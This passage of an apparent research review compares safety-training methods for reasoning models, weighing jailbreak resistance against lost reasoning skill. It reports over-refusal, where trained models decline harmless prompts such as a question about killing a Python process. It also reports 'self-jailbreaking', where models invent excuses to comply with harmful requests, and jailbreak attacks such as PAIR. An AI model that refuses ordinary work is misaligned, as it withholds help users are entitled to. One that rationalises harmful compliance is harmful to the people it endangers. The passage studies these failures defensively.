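| Improved prompt | 397 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 13.0% | 7.5% | 62.7 |

The RealSafe prompt accounts for most of the gain, even though it doesn't mention fiction or personas. A teacher firmly instructed to refuse probably spends less of its reasoning on how to go along with the request. The additional clauses halved attack success under PAIR again, but over-refusal rose slightly and the average reasoning score fell about two points below its level before safety training. Nearly all of the drop in reasoning score came from Qwen3-14B and the 8-billion-parameter R1-distilled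 Llama model. Because the clauses changed together, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

The Improved prompt did not remove all the risky patterns. In one trace produced with it, DeepSeek-R1 plans to open with an evil laugh, as the user asked, and then refuse, which is weak vacillation by the researchers' definition. In a sample failure, a model trained on these traces reasons that it should refuse and begins its answer with "Sorry", but then writes a guide to fraud.

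The Improved prompt also made less difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the teacher than with DeepSeek-R1. The 7B model trained on unedited Gemini traces had an average attack success rate of 30.0%, and the prompt roughly halved it. With DeepSeek-R1, the prompt cut the rate from 38.0% to less than a fifth of that.

### SafeChain

The weakness of unedited traces had already appeared in SafeChain, which Jiang and colleagues released in February 2025 and described as the first safety training dataset with long reasoning traces. They took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, half harmful and half harmless, with half of each group disguised. They had the 70-billion-parameter R1-distilled Llama model answer each prompt five times. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard judged all five responses safe, then picked one of the five at random. The final 40,000 examples contain 22,112 harmless prompts and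 17,888 harmful ones.

The filter keeps a request only if all five of the teacher's responses are safe, but the teacher responded safely to only 55% of StrongREJECT prompts. The filter therefore favours requests the teacher handled reliably and discards those where it responded inconsistently, which are the cases where a good example would help a student most. Llama Guard is also unlikely to reject weak vacillation.

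For comparison, Jiang and colleagues built WJ-40K, which pairs the same prompts with safe answers from GPT-3.5, without reasoning traces. They trained two R1-distilled models on each dataset. The safety columns give the share of safe responses.

| Model | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 7B | 36.4% | 49.6% | 83.4% | 40.0% | 39.3% |
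| with SafeChain | 53.4% | 61.2% | 83.6% | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| with WJ-40K | 95.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% | 33.3% | 14.5% |
| R1-distilled 8B | 46.6% | 48.8% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 40.4% |
| with SafeChain | 62.3% | 62.8% | 83.2% | 43.3% | 40.5% |
| with WJ-40K | 98.1% | 97.2% | 70.0% | 16.7% | 17.4% |

SafeChain made the models moderately safer and left most of their skill in mathematics and programming intact. WJ-40K made them far safer but more than halved their scores on LiveCodeBench. The two datasets differ in their teachers as well as in whether they contain traces, so these results don't show that a model must trade reasoning for safety. Jiang and colleagues credit the safety of WJ-40K to GPT-3.5's strict moderation, which makes its success weak evidence that traces are bad for safety. Its harmless examples also lack traces, which may have taught the models to skip their thinking on ordinary tasks.

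Other researchers found SafeChain less effective, and more damaging to reasoning, than Jiang and colleagues had reported. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested it on the 8B model with a harmfulness score from 0 to 1. Under PAIR, the original model scored 0.71, compared with 0.68 after SafeChain and 0.25 after training on their own 15,000 RealSafe traces. The RealSafe data contained no harmless prompts, however, and the model trained on it fully refused 35.6% of safe XSTest prompts, against 0.4% for SafeChain. On AIME, SafeChain lowered the model's accuracy from 50.6% to 40.5%, whereas Jiang and colleagues had reported a large rise. The results differ mostly because Jiang and colleagues recorded a starting score of only 16.7%, possibly because they had the model always choose the most probable next token, which can trap R1 models in repetition. The apparent gain in mathematics was probably a recovery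 from this problem.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, trained three newer models, all Qwen3, on SafeChain's 40,000 unedited traces. The training brought little or no safety benefit. Average attack success over five tests went from 41.7% to 42.3% at 8 billion parameters, from 36.3% to 39.5% at 14 billion and from 39.8% to 38.8% at 32 billion. Average reasoning scores fell by between five and nine points.

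### How reasoning models talk themselves into complying

Other reasoning models also produce vacillating traces like DeepSeek-R1's. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) compared nine open reasoning models, with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, to the models they were trained from. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT prompts. After reasoning training on subjects such as mathematics and programming, the rates ranged from 60% to 95%. The prompts were undisguised, and the models generated their own excuses for answering, such as that the user might be a security professional, that the question was hypothetical or that the act might be legal somewhere. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking.

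Self-jailbreaking did not obviously come from the training data. The s1.1 models learned to reason from 1,000 examples, and Yong and Bach found none of the phrases typical of self-jailbreaking in them, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical". The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the trace correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked three of the models to classify the prompts as safe or unsafe, the models were right 95% to 99% of the time.

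Yong and Bach measured two patterns in a model's internal activity, one associated with compliance and the other with seeing a request as harmful. After an excuse, the compliance pattern grew stronger and the harm pattern grew weaker. Neither changed much when they had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. Artificially strengthening the harm pattern after an excuse made the model refuse more often. These experiments used 102 examples from one 7B model, but they suggest that the excuses contribute to compliance.

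Estimates of how many failures self-jailbreaking explains vary widely. Yong and Bach attribute 20% to 60% of harmful answers to it, depending on the model. Mao and colleagues also use the term and put the figure at 93.7% for DeepSeek-R1, but their definition is broader, covering any trace that recognises the harm and still leads to a harmful answer. They also used disguised prompts from WildJailbreak, where the user may already have supplied the excuse. In 57% of DeepSeek-R1's cases the model assumed that a warning would make the answer acceptable, and in 41% it reinterpreted the request as innocent. On either estimate, many failures come after the model has noticed the harm, so training it to notice harm is not enough.

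This helps explain why selecting safe responses works badly. DeepSeek-R1 tends to reason both for and against complying with harmful requests. Filtering keeps the traces that end in a safe response, but a student trained on them still learns to reason both ways, and it may decide to comply under an attack like PAIR.

### What content contributes apart from length

Of the reasoning traces that Zhang and colleagues compared, the unedited ones were the longest and least effective. Training on short reasoning worked about as well against the PAIR attack as using the Improved prompt, with an attack success rate of 13.5%. The short reasoning came from GPT-4o, a chat model that was told to be brief, which left less room for wavering.

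Mao and colleagues come closest to testing content while holding length fixed. They had Qwen3-8B write flawed traces, then added a passage in which the model checks its reasoning, finds the mistake and refuses. They trained two versions of the model on the same examples. One learned from the whole text. The other still had the flawed reasoning in its context, but that part did not count towards the loss, so the model learned only the check and the refusal. Attack success under PAIR was 81.7% before training, 59.8% after training on the whole text and 26.8% when the flawed reasoning was excluded from the loss. Excluding it also concentrates the training on the refusal, which may account for part of the difference.

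A trace can contain an excuse and still teach safety. Yong and Bach added 50 policy-based traces from STAR-1 to the 1,000 reasoning examples for s1.1-7B and retrained the model, starting again from its chat model. Attack success on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%. About 37% of the new model's safe responses still contained an excuse, but the model went on to refuse. In one, it considers that the user may be curious or studying but decides that refusing is better. The long safety reasoning in the main comparison also often raises an excuse and then rejects it. The unedited traces lack this firm rejection, which a short trace can supply as well as a long one.

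## What does a refusal without reasoning do to a reasoning model?

If a firm refusal matters more than the reasoning before it, a developer could train a model on refusals alone. Huang and colleagues tried this in March 2025. Their model almost stopped giving harmful answers but lost about half of its accuracy on mathematics and science questions, a loss they called the safety tax. Later experiments with the same refusals found losses ranging from almost nothing to two thirds of a model's accuracy, so the loss depends on the training method as well as the refusals.

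### The Safety Tax experiment

Huang and colleagues trained one copy of s1.1-32B on each of two datasets. For the first, DirectRefusal, they took harmful questions and refusals from an existing dataset and added the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", before every refusal. The second was a sample of plain harmful questions from SafeChain, with their long reasoning traces. Each dataset had 1,000 examples and no harmless prompts. They updated all of the model's weights in five passes through the data, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

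The reasoning tests were AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA (198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). The safety test used 1,000 undisguised questions from the BeaverTails collection.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct (chat model) | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
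| with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

After training on DirectRefusal, the reasoning model scored lower on every benchmark than the chat model it was built from, so DirectRefusal did more than undo the reasoning training. A loss of 214 out of 500 problems on MATH-500 is too large to be due to chance. The harm from SafeChain is less certain, because nearly half of the drop in the average comes from AIME, where three problems are worth ten points.

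Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models that share the same chat model, using GPQA alone to measure reasoning.

| Model | GPQA: before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | Harmful answers: before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

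DirectRefusal again made the models much safer but lowered their scores by about 15 points. LIMO32B scored lower after training on SafeChain and also gave slightly more harmful answers.

Researchers still treat the safety tax as an open problem. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance $J_r$ when safety training changes a model's weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$:

$$\text{tax} = \max\bigl(0,\; J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\bigr).$$

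This measures how much one training run degraded the model. It doesn't separate the effect of the refusals from that of the learning rate or the lack of harmless examples.

### How refusals could damage mathematics

None of the DirectRefusal examples mentions mathematics, but there are three ways they could affect it.

The most direct effect is that the model learns to stop thinking. A reasoning model usually starts its trace by restating the problem, so the words "I should not answer" have a low probability at first. This makes the loss on those words large, and training changes the weights a lot to make them more likely. It does the same for the marker that ends the trace one sentence later. Because the refusal sentence is always the same, the model can predict it without using the prompt.

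The lack of harmless examples makes this worse. DirectRefusal contains only harmful prompts, so a model that writes the fixed thought for every prompt has the same loss as one that writes it only for harmful prompts. Training favours the second model only to the extent that the original model already treated harmful and harmless prompts differently.

The third explanation is that the training text is unfamiliar to the model. Training on words a model was unlikely to write changes it more than training on words it would have written anyway, and the changes can affect other tasks. Huang and colleagues suggested this because training on SafeChain lowered the R1-distilled 32B model's GPQA score by only one point. An R1-distilled model had written the SafeChain traces, so their style was familiar.

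Some of the lost accuracy may come from models wrongly refusing to answer rather than from lost skill. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports that models trained on DirectRefusal in the same way often refused to answer programming problems. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that s1.1-7B, after training on DirectRefusal, declined about half of the harmless XSTest prompts, often with the fixed thought.

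Their results on easy mathematics support the same conclusion. If the models had only stopped reasoning at length, accuracy should have fallen most on hard problems. But when Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, its accuracy on the grade-school problems in GSM8K fell from 94.1% to 58.1%, twice the drop on MATH-500. The 7B model fell from 81.0% to 26.6% on GSM8K, while a chat model of the same size scored 60.4% without a long reasoning trace. Refusals would explain these results well. If refusals were the only cause of the losses in the original experiment, s1.1-32B must have refused about 40% of the GPQA questions it could otherwise answer, 47% of those in MATH-500 and 67% of those in AIME. Counting how many of the wrong answers were refusals would test this.

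### Putting the refusals in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues, who include the first author of the original experiment, tested the third explanation. They asked s1.1-7B to rewrite each trace and answer from a safety dataset in its own words. If a rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or commented on the task, they used the original text instead. They then trained the model on the result, with the same learning rate and number of passes as Huang and colleagues.

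Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks. Training on the original DirectRefusal data reduced this to 18.5%, and training on the rewritten data reduced it to 48.7%. On three safety tests, 99.5% of responses were safe after training on the original data and 96.3% after training on the rewritten data. For s1.1-32B, the reasoning average fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original data and to 60.1% with the rewritten data.

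Rewriting clearly helps. It makes the text more familiar to the model, and it also adds variety. A thousand rewrites of one sentence will differ from each other, so the model no longer learns a fixed thought. Xie and colleagues also rewrote two other datasets, and the results suggest that this variety matters. For R1-ACT, whose traces use stock phrases, rewriting raised the reasoning average from 21.1% to 42.3%. For STAR-1, whose long traces already vary, it raised the average only from 40.7% to 44.1%. If unfamiliar style were the main problem, STAR-1 should have gained more. Training on the rewritten datasets still lowered the average by 9 to 16 points, so some of the damage must have another cause.

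The amount of training is one possible explanation for the loss of reasoning accuracy. Ten DirectRefusal examples were enough to raise the share of safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3%. As Xie and colleagues added more, safety improved only modestly, while reasoning accuracy kept falling, from 56.6% with 100 examples to 16.4% with the largest subset they tried. *ThinkSafe* extends the idea of training on familiar text by having the model write its own safety reasoning from the start.

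### The same refusals with gentler training

The Safety Tax experiment used a learning rate ten times the one that worked best for Zhang and colleagues. The optimiser, AdamW, changes each weight by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate, so a tenfold increase can move the weights much further from their starting values.

A rerun suggests this matters a great deal. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained five R1-distilled models on DirectRefusal. Each reasoning score below is an average over three mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark, and each harmfulness figure is an average over two sets of plain questions and four kinds of jailbreak.

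| R1-distilled model | Reasoning | Harmful answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 36.1 → 35.4 | 69.8% → 7.5% | 2.0% → 72.4% |
| 7B | 72.6 → 55.8 | 82.2% → 6.8% | 0.0% → 29.2% |
| 8B | 58.1 → 54.1 | 83.5% → 10.6% | 0.4% → 18.8% |
| 14B | 74.4 → 71.9 | 78.8% → 11.5% | 0.8% → 14.8% |
| 32B | 76.0 → 75.7 | 82.5% → 6.7% | 0.0% → 15.6% |

The 32B model, which lost 15 points on GPQA in the original experiment, kept nearly all of its reasoning skill here. Only the 7B model lost a lot, and more than two thirds of its loss came from the programming benchmark, where it fell from 77.4% to 31.1%. In and colleagues trained their own models at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and updated only a small set of added weights. If they did the same with DirectRefusal, this gentler training probably explains why the results differ from the original experiment, although the benchmarks differ too.

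The rerun also tested jailbreaks and harmless prompts, whereas the original safety tests covered only plain harmful questions. The models resisted jailbreaks fairly well but refused many harmless prompts, even when their mathematical ability was intact. A mathematics problem looks nothing like a harmful request, so a model can tell the two apart more easily than it can judge the borderline prompts in XSTest.

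Harmless training examples can reduce over-refusal with little effect on reasoning. In and colleagues varied the number of harmless examples in their dataset of short, structured traces from 0 to 500. Over-refusal in the 7B model fell from 84.4% to 2.0%, while its reasoning score stayed between 68.0 and 70.7. But harmful answers rose from 14.3% with 100 harmless examples to 73.4% with 500. Zhang and colleagues also found that reasoning barely changed when they left out their 100 harmless examples.

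Harmless examples don't protect a model from harsh training either. R1-ACT, an earlier dataset from In and colleagues, includes some, yet s1.1-7B lost almost 37 points when Xie and colleagues trained it on that dataset at the higher rate. The tests that varied the number of harmless examples used traces that address the request, so such examples may do more for reasoning when the trace is fixed or empty. When Zhang and colleagues mixed bare refusals with 4,000 worked mathematics problems, the average reasoning score fell by less than a point.

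Training on bare refusals can damage a reasoning model's math ability even at a low learning rate. In Zhang and colleagues' revised run, which used a low rate and included 100 harmless examples, the R1-distilled 32B model's score on MATH-500 fell from 92.2% to 52.2%.

### Low-rank adapters

Another way to limit the damage is to restrict how training can change the weights. A language model stores most of its weights in large matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

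$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a scaling constant and $r$, the rank, is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 25 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 1 adjusts 10,000. The adapter can change what the matrix does in only $r$ independent directions.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained the 7B and 14B R1-distilled models on DirectRefusal, at the same learning rate as Huang and colleagues and without harmless examples. They compared five passes of full fine-tuning with ten passes of LoRA. Full fine-tuning made the models safe but less accurate. The best 7B models trained with LoRA matched or slightly beat the original on AIME and two programming benchmarks and did slightly worse on GPQA. They scored about three points lower on safety than with full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the 14B model was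 about as safe as with full fine-tuning, but its reasoning was slightly and consistently worse than the original's.

A very low rank was enough. Reasoning declined only slightly as the rank rose from 1 to 8, but a rank of 64 was worse for both reasoning and safety. Full fine-tuning changed most layers in the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that refusing takes only a few directions, so most of these changes were unnecessary and could interfere with reasoning.

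They illustrate the argument with a linear model whose weights $W$ already solve an old task. The inputs for a new task, refusal, have a strong signal of size $s$ in a few directions and faint noise of size $\sigma$ in all the others, including those the old task uses. If $\Theta$ is the ideal solution to the new task and $P$ picks out its directions, the loss on the new task is

$$L(W) = s^2\lVert P(W-\Theta)\rVert^2 + \sigma^2\lVert (I-P)W\rVert^2.$$

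The second term reaches zero only when $W$ has nothing left outside the refusal directions, so full fine-tuning, run to the end, erases the old skill completely. LoRA can change only $r$ directions and uses them for refusal first. If $r$ is $\Delta$ more than refusal requires, the damage to the old task is at most about $\Delta/d$ of the damage from erasing it completely, where $d$ is the number of directions the old skill occupies. Reasoning presumably occupies many, so a few spare directions do little harm.

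The same equation shows why gentler training might be enough. With a step size of $\eta$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error on refusals by $1-2\eta s^2$ and the old skill by $1-2\eta\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma$ is much smaller than $s$, the model learns to refuse long before it forgets the old task, so a developer who stops early gets most of the refusals and preserves most of the old skill. Real models are not linear, and harmful requests share many features with harmless ones, but this fits the finding that a model learns most of the refusals from ten examples.

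It also complicates the case for LoRA. An adapter usually starts at zero and changes the full matrix only through a product of small numbers, so the same learning rate probably moves the model less than in full fine-tuning. Some of LoRA's benefit may therefore come from changing the weights less, rather than from changing them in fewer directions. LoRA also gave a poor tradeoff on a small chat model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that following instructions occupies fewer directions than reasoning, though they tested only one such model.

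Xie and colleagues' results seem to contradict these, but their training on DirectRefusal probably had almost no effect. They trained s1.1-7B with LoRA on a compressed copy of the weights, and it kept its reasoning skill but became no safer. Its scores on all three main safety tests and two of the four reasoning tests were identical to those before training, so this result is weak evidence about LoRA. With the rewritten refusals, the same method raised the share of safe responses to 98.7% and left the reasoning average at 59.2%, slightly above where it started.

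### The disagreement over SafeChain

Huang and colleagues found that training on SafeChain's long traces also weakened reasoning, whereas Jiang and colleagues had reported little loss. The two groups trained very differently. Jiang and colleagues used the full dataset, including its harmless prompts, and made two passes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Their models were R1-distilled, like the teacher. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 harmful examples and made five passes at five times that learning rate. Their main model, s1.1-32B, had learned to reason from far fewer traces than the R1-distilled models.

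In and colleagues trained models on the same 1,000 examples as Huang and colleagues. The average reasoning score rose from 65.9 to 68.1 for s1.1-14B and from 76.0 to 76.9 for the R1-distilled 32B model, but fell from 72.6 to 67.1 for the R1-distilled 7B model. So a dataset of only harmful requests doesn't have to damage reasoning, which again suggests that the harsher training was the main cause of the loss.

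With all 40,000 examples, the 7B model lost 10.6 points and the 32B model gained 3.2. Much of this is noise from AIME, whose few problems each model attempted only once. Without AIME, the 7B model lost about five points and the 32B model hardly changed.

Part of the disagreement also comes from how Jiang and colleagues measured programming skill. In their tests, training on SafeChain raised the 7B model's score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 39.0% to 63.4%. Training on WJ-40K, which contains GPT-3.5's answers without reasoning traces, raised it to 62.2%. Safety training would not be expected to teach programming, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that the standard test software caused the gains. It began each answer with a sentence introducing a finished program, which made reasoning models skip their thinking and made models that would have refused write code instead. The model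 scored 77.4% before safety training when In and colleagues tested it, so the apparent gain was probably an artefact.

This doesn't affect the mathematics results, where SafeChain left the 7B model's score on MATH-500 almost unchanged. SafeChain may suit R1-distilled models because they already write in its style. The Qwen3 models that Mao and colleagues trained on the same data lost reasoning skill.

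## Can a few fixed words of safety text replace the trace?

DirectRefusal uses fixed text for both the model's thought and its refusal. A developer could instead fix only the opening words and let the model write the rest. This might be enough if the model already recognises harmful requests and only has to be prompted to consider the harm before starting the task. Related methods add a one-sentence verdict to the trace or train the model to decide before the trace begins.

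### Eight tokens and an open trace

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, trained two R1-distilled models to start reasoning about harmful prompts with "Let's think about safety first". They call this eight-token sentence the safety primer. The training example stops after the primer and leaves the trace open, so nothing in it shows the model what to think next or whether to refuse. If $s_1,\dots,s_8$ are the tokens of the primer, the loss for a harmful prompt $x$ is

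$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafePath}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{8}\log p(s_i \mid x, s_{<i}).$$

This is the usual loss with every later token masked out. DirectRefusal has a fixed thought $t$, a marker $e$ that ends the trace, and a refusal $a$, and all three count towards its loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DirectRefusal}} = -\sum_{i}\log p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i}) - \log p(e \mid x, t) - \sum_{j}\log p(a_j \mid x, t, e, a_{<j}).$$

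The last two terms train the model to stop thinking and refuse. SafePath has neither term, so the refusal has to come from the model's own reasoning.

The method needs very little data. Jeung and colleagues used 400 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak for the 7B model. For the 8B model they used 40, along with 40 mathematics problems with full solutions. The 8B model's safety training covered 320 tokens in total, and the run took a minute and a half.

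On StrongREJECT, the 8B model's harmfulness score fell from 37.3 to 0.0 and the 7B model's from 49.2 to 10.4. PAIR's success rates fell from 95.0% and 66.3% but stayed above 25% against both models. The 7B model kept nearly all of its accuracy on MATH-500, but the 8B model lost 6.4 points, more than the 3.8 it lost after training on DirectRefusal. Jeung and colleagues did not test the models on XSTest, so these results don't show how often the primer causes needless refusals.

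Most of the improvement on StrongREJECT came from the wording of the primer. When Jeung and colleagues inserted it at the start of the trace without training the model, the score fell to 9.8 for the 8B model and 14.8 for the 7B model. Training mainly teaches the model to write the primer without help. A similar sentence at the end of the trace left harmfulness 18 to 30 points higher than the primer did at the start, probably because the model had already worked out a harmful answer by then.

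The choice of words matters even more. Jeung and colleagues trained the 8B model the same way on two other openings, again leaving the trace open.

| Opening | Harmful answers (BeaverTails) | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 90.4% | 44.4% | 53.3% |
| "Let's think about safety first", inserted without training | 20.7% | 80.6% | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| "Let's think about safety first" | 7.7% | 84.0% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
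| "I think it's a harmful request" | 2.7% | 47.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% |
| "I can't answer this question for safety reasons" | 2.0% | 75.8% | 42.9% | 36.7% |

The two alternatives reduced harmful answers further but seriously damaged performance in mathematics, even though neither dictates how the trace ends. In one example, all three trained models wrote their safety sentence in response to a harmless currency conversion problem. The model with the primer then solved the problem, but the other two ended their traces and declined because their openings had already judged the request harmful. To protect reasoning, the opening therefore has to leave both the rest of the trace and the question of harm open, so that a model that uses it by mistake wastes only eight tokens.

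The primer often appeared more than once in a response, although training placed it only at the start. The 8B model wrote it 0.22 times per problem on MATH-500, 1.71 times per prompt on StrongREJECT and more than eight times per prompt under PAIR. Jeung and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model returns to the primer when its reasoning becomes unsafe. The model may also just be repeating a sentence already in its trace, as language models tend to do. Deleting the later copies and letting the model continue would show whether they prevent harmful answers.

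### A one-sentence verdict

In *R1-ACT*, Kim and colleagues (2025) also start from the idea that reasoning models contain knowledge of what is harmful but fail to use it. They gave R1-distilled and chat models 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak and asked whether each prompt was harmful. They also compared the probabilities that each model gave to "harmful" and "benign" as the next word of a verdict. On both tests, the reasoning models did about as well as the chat models.

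However, models asked for a judgement still complied with more than half of harmful requests on average. When In and colleagues added an instruction to decide whether a request was harmful before responding, average compliance fell from 80.2% to 54.6% for the R1-distilled 7B model and from 82.7% to 51.0% for the 8B model.

R1-Act therefore trains the model to judge the request and act on that judgement. The trace for a harmful prompt has three parts. The first is a sentence from an existing SafeChain trace that restates the request. The second, which GPT-4o wrote, starts with "I think this instruction is" and gives a verdict with a reason. The third is a fixed sentence saying that no further consideration is necessary. The training example ends when the trace closes and contains no refusal, so the model has to produce one itself. R1-Act supervises the whole of a very short trace, whereas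 SafePath supervises only the opening.

The dataset has 900 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. The harmless examples follow the same pattern but continue with full reasoning and an answer. The average across all examples is 171 tokens. If the harmless ones are about as long as the average SafeChain example (1,052 tokens), the harmful ones average about 70 tokens.

In and colleagues also tested each part of the method separately. The table gives results for the 7B and 8B models, in that order. Over-refusal here is the share of safe XSTest prompts that the models didn't comply with.

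| Training | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1%, 79.4% | 0.4%, 0.4% | 72.6, 58.1 |
| Refusals without the three-part trace | 3.3%, 2.1% | 45.2%, 34.8% | 55.8, 54.1 |
| Three-part trace, harmful prompts only | 4.1%, 7.8% | 77.6%, 74.8% | 69.8, 58.7 |
| Three-part trace, with 100 harmless prompts | 17.1%, 9.8% | 30.4%, 12.0% | 69.5, 59.8 |

The three-part trace preserved reasoning much better than plain refusals did, but without harmless examples it made over-refusal worse. As with DirectRefusal's fixed thought, the model could learn to write "harmful" for every prompt without judging the prompt. Adding harmless examples reduced over-refusal but raised the 7B model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 4.1% to 17.1%, which suggests that the model had been safer partly because it refused almost everything.

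Even with the harmless examples, the verdict can depend on surface features of the request. The trained 7B model labeled a question about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) as potentially harmful. It labeled a request for instructions on making a toxic gas as harmless when the user said it was for educational purposes.

Xie and colleagues found another weakness when they trained s1.1-7B on R1-Act. The model gave safe responses to 98.4% of the prompts in three safety tests, but it still gave harmful answers to 40.0% of BeaverTails questions, compared with 1.2% after training on DirectRefusal. A trace that depends on the model's verdict protects only against requests the model classifies as harmful, and the model may have failed to classify many BeaverTails questions that way.

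### Deciding before the trace begins

PreSafe moves the safety decision to before the model writes anything. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* presents the method as a response to the finding that R1-distilled models are much safer with thinking turned off. Jeung and colleagues found the same in their tests. When they forced an empty trace on the 7B model, its average harmfulness fell from 45.3 to 4.3, compared with 18.5 for the inserted primer, but its average reasoning score fell from 65.3 to 47.3. PreSafe is meant to make the model as safe on harmful prompts as it is with an empty trace, while keeping its thinking on other prompts.

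The researchers first record which prompts a safe model refuses. This can be the same reasoning model with thinking turned off. They train a small classifier to predict these refusals, then use it to assign each training prompt $x_j$ a refusal probability $p'_j$. Next they attach a temporary output layer, called a linear head, to the reasoning model. The head reads the model's internal representation of the prompt, averaged over its tokens, and makes its own estimate $p_j$. The training loss is

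$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Bigl[p'_j\log p_j + (1-p'_j)\log(1-p_j)\Bigr],$$

where $M$ is the number of prompts and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with direct refusals for harmful prompts and full reasoning for harmless ones. The second term is smallest when the head's estimates match the classifier's. Because it also changes the model's own weights, it pushes the model to represent harmful and harmless prompts differently before it writes the first token. After training, the researchers discard the classifier and the head.

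GPT-5 generated all the prompts, about 5,000 harmful ones in many styles of disguise and 3,000 harmless ones. Across six reasoning models, attack success fell from 26–67% to 3–7% on StrongREJECT, and from 51–64% to 14–25% on WildJailbreak. Under PAIR it fell to 3.7% or less, but the PAIR prompts came from attacks on other models, so they are easier to resist than prompts adapted to the model under attack. The two models tested on reasoning scored about the same as before.

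An experiment with the R1-distilled 7B model shows how much the head contributes. Fine-tuning alone lowered attack success on StrongREJECT from 66.0% to 11.2%, and adding the head lowered it further to 5.4%. On the disguised prompts of WildJailbreak, fine-tuning alone lowered it only from 64.4% to 53.6%, while the full method lowered it to 18.8%. We can interpret these results with the earlier approximation for bare refusals, $\mathrm{ASR} \approx (1-q)h$, where $h$ is the chance of complying once the model starts to think and $q$ is the share of disguised requests that it recognises at once. If $h$ stays at its original value, the head raised $q$ from about 17% to 71%, which suggests that the original model lacked some of the information needed to recognise disguised requests.

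PreSafe's effect on needless refusals is hard to judge. After training, the models declined between 7.0% and 13.8% of 500 ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset. That is high for requests that aren't designed to look harmful, but the same models had declined between 4.0% and 16.8% before training, by the same measure, and two of them declined fewer requests afterward. XSTest would be a harder test because its safe requests resemble harmful ones.

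### Traces that the model writes for itself

*ThinkSafe* (January 2026) compares several of these short targets with full traces that the model writes for itself. To obtain a trace, the researchers add an instruction to the harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." A frozen copy of the model then writes its reasoning and refusal. It also responds to harmless prompts without the added instruction. The researchers discard any response that Llama Guard 3 classifies as unsafe, remove the instruction, and train the model on the remaining responses. The prompts come from SafeChain.

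The instruction gives the model the verdict, so the model only has to find reasons when it writes the trace. After training, it has to reach the verdict without the instruction. Filtering without the instruction didn't work. The researchers measured this with a safety average that combines the harmful response rates on three tests with the over-refusal rate on XSTest, so lower is better. When they kept a prompt only if five ordinary responses to it were all safe, as SafeChain does, Qwen3-8B's average went from 19.6% to 21.3%. With the full method, it was 4.5%.

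The case for self-written traces is that they change the model less. Let $p$ be the original model's distribution over responses to a prompt, $\alpha$ the probability that the filter accepts one of them, and $p^+$ the distribution of the accepted responses. For any other distribution $r$ of acceptable responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. The first term on the right is the same for every set of acceptable responses. The second is zero only when $r = p^+$, so the model's own accepted responses are the closest safe target. This holds exactly for the harmless prompts, but on harmful prompts the instruction changes the responses. Another theorem bounds the divergence this adds but doesn't guarantee that it is small.

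Measurements support the idea. Qwen3-1.7B had a perplexity of 1.55 on ThinkSafe's traces and 7.35 on STAR-1's, where 1 would mean that the model predicted every token with certainty. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-1.7B on traces that an R1-distilled model of similar size wrote under the same instruction, its reasoning score fell by 22.6 points.

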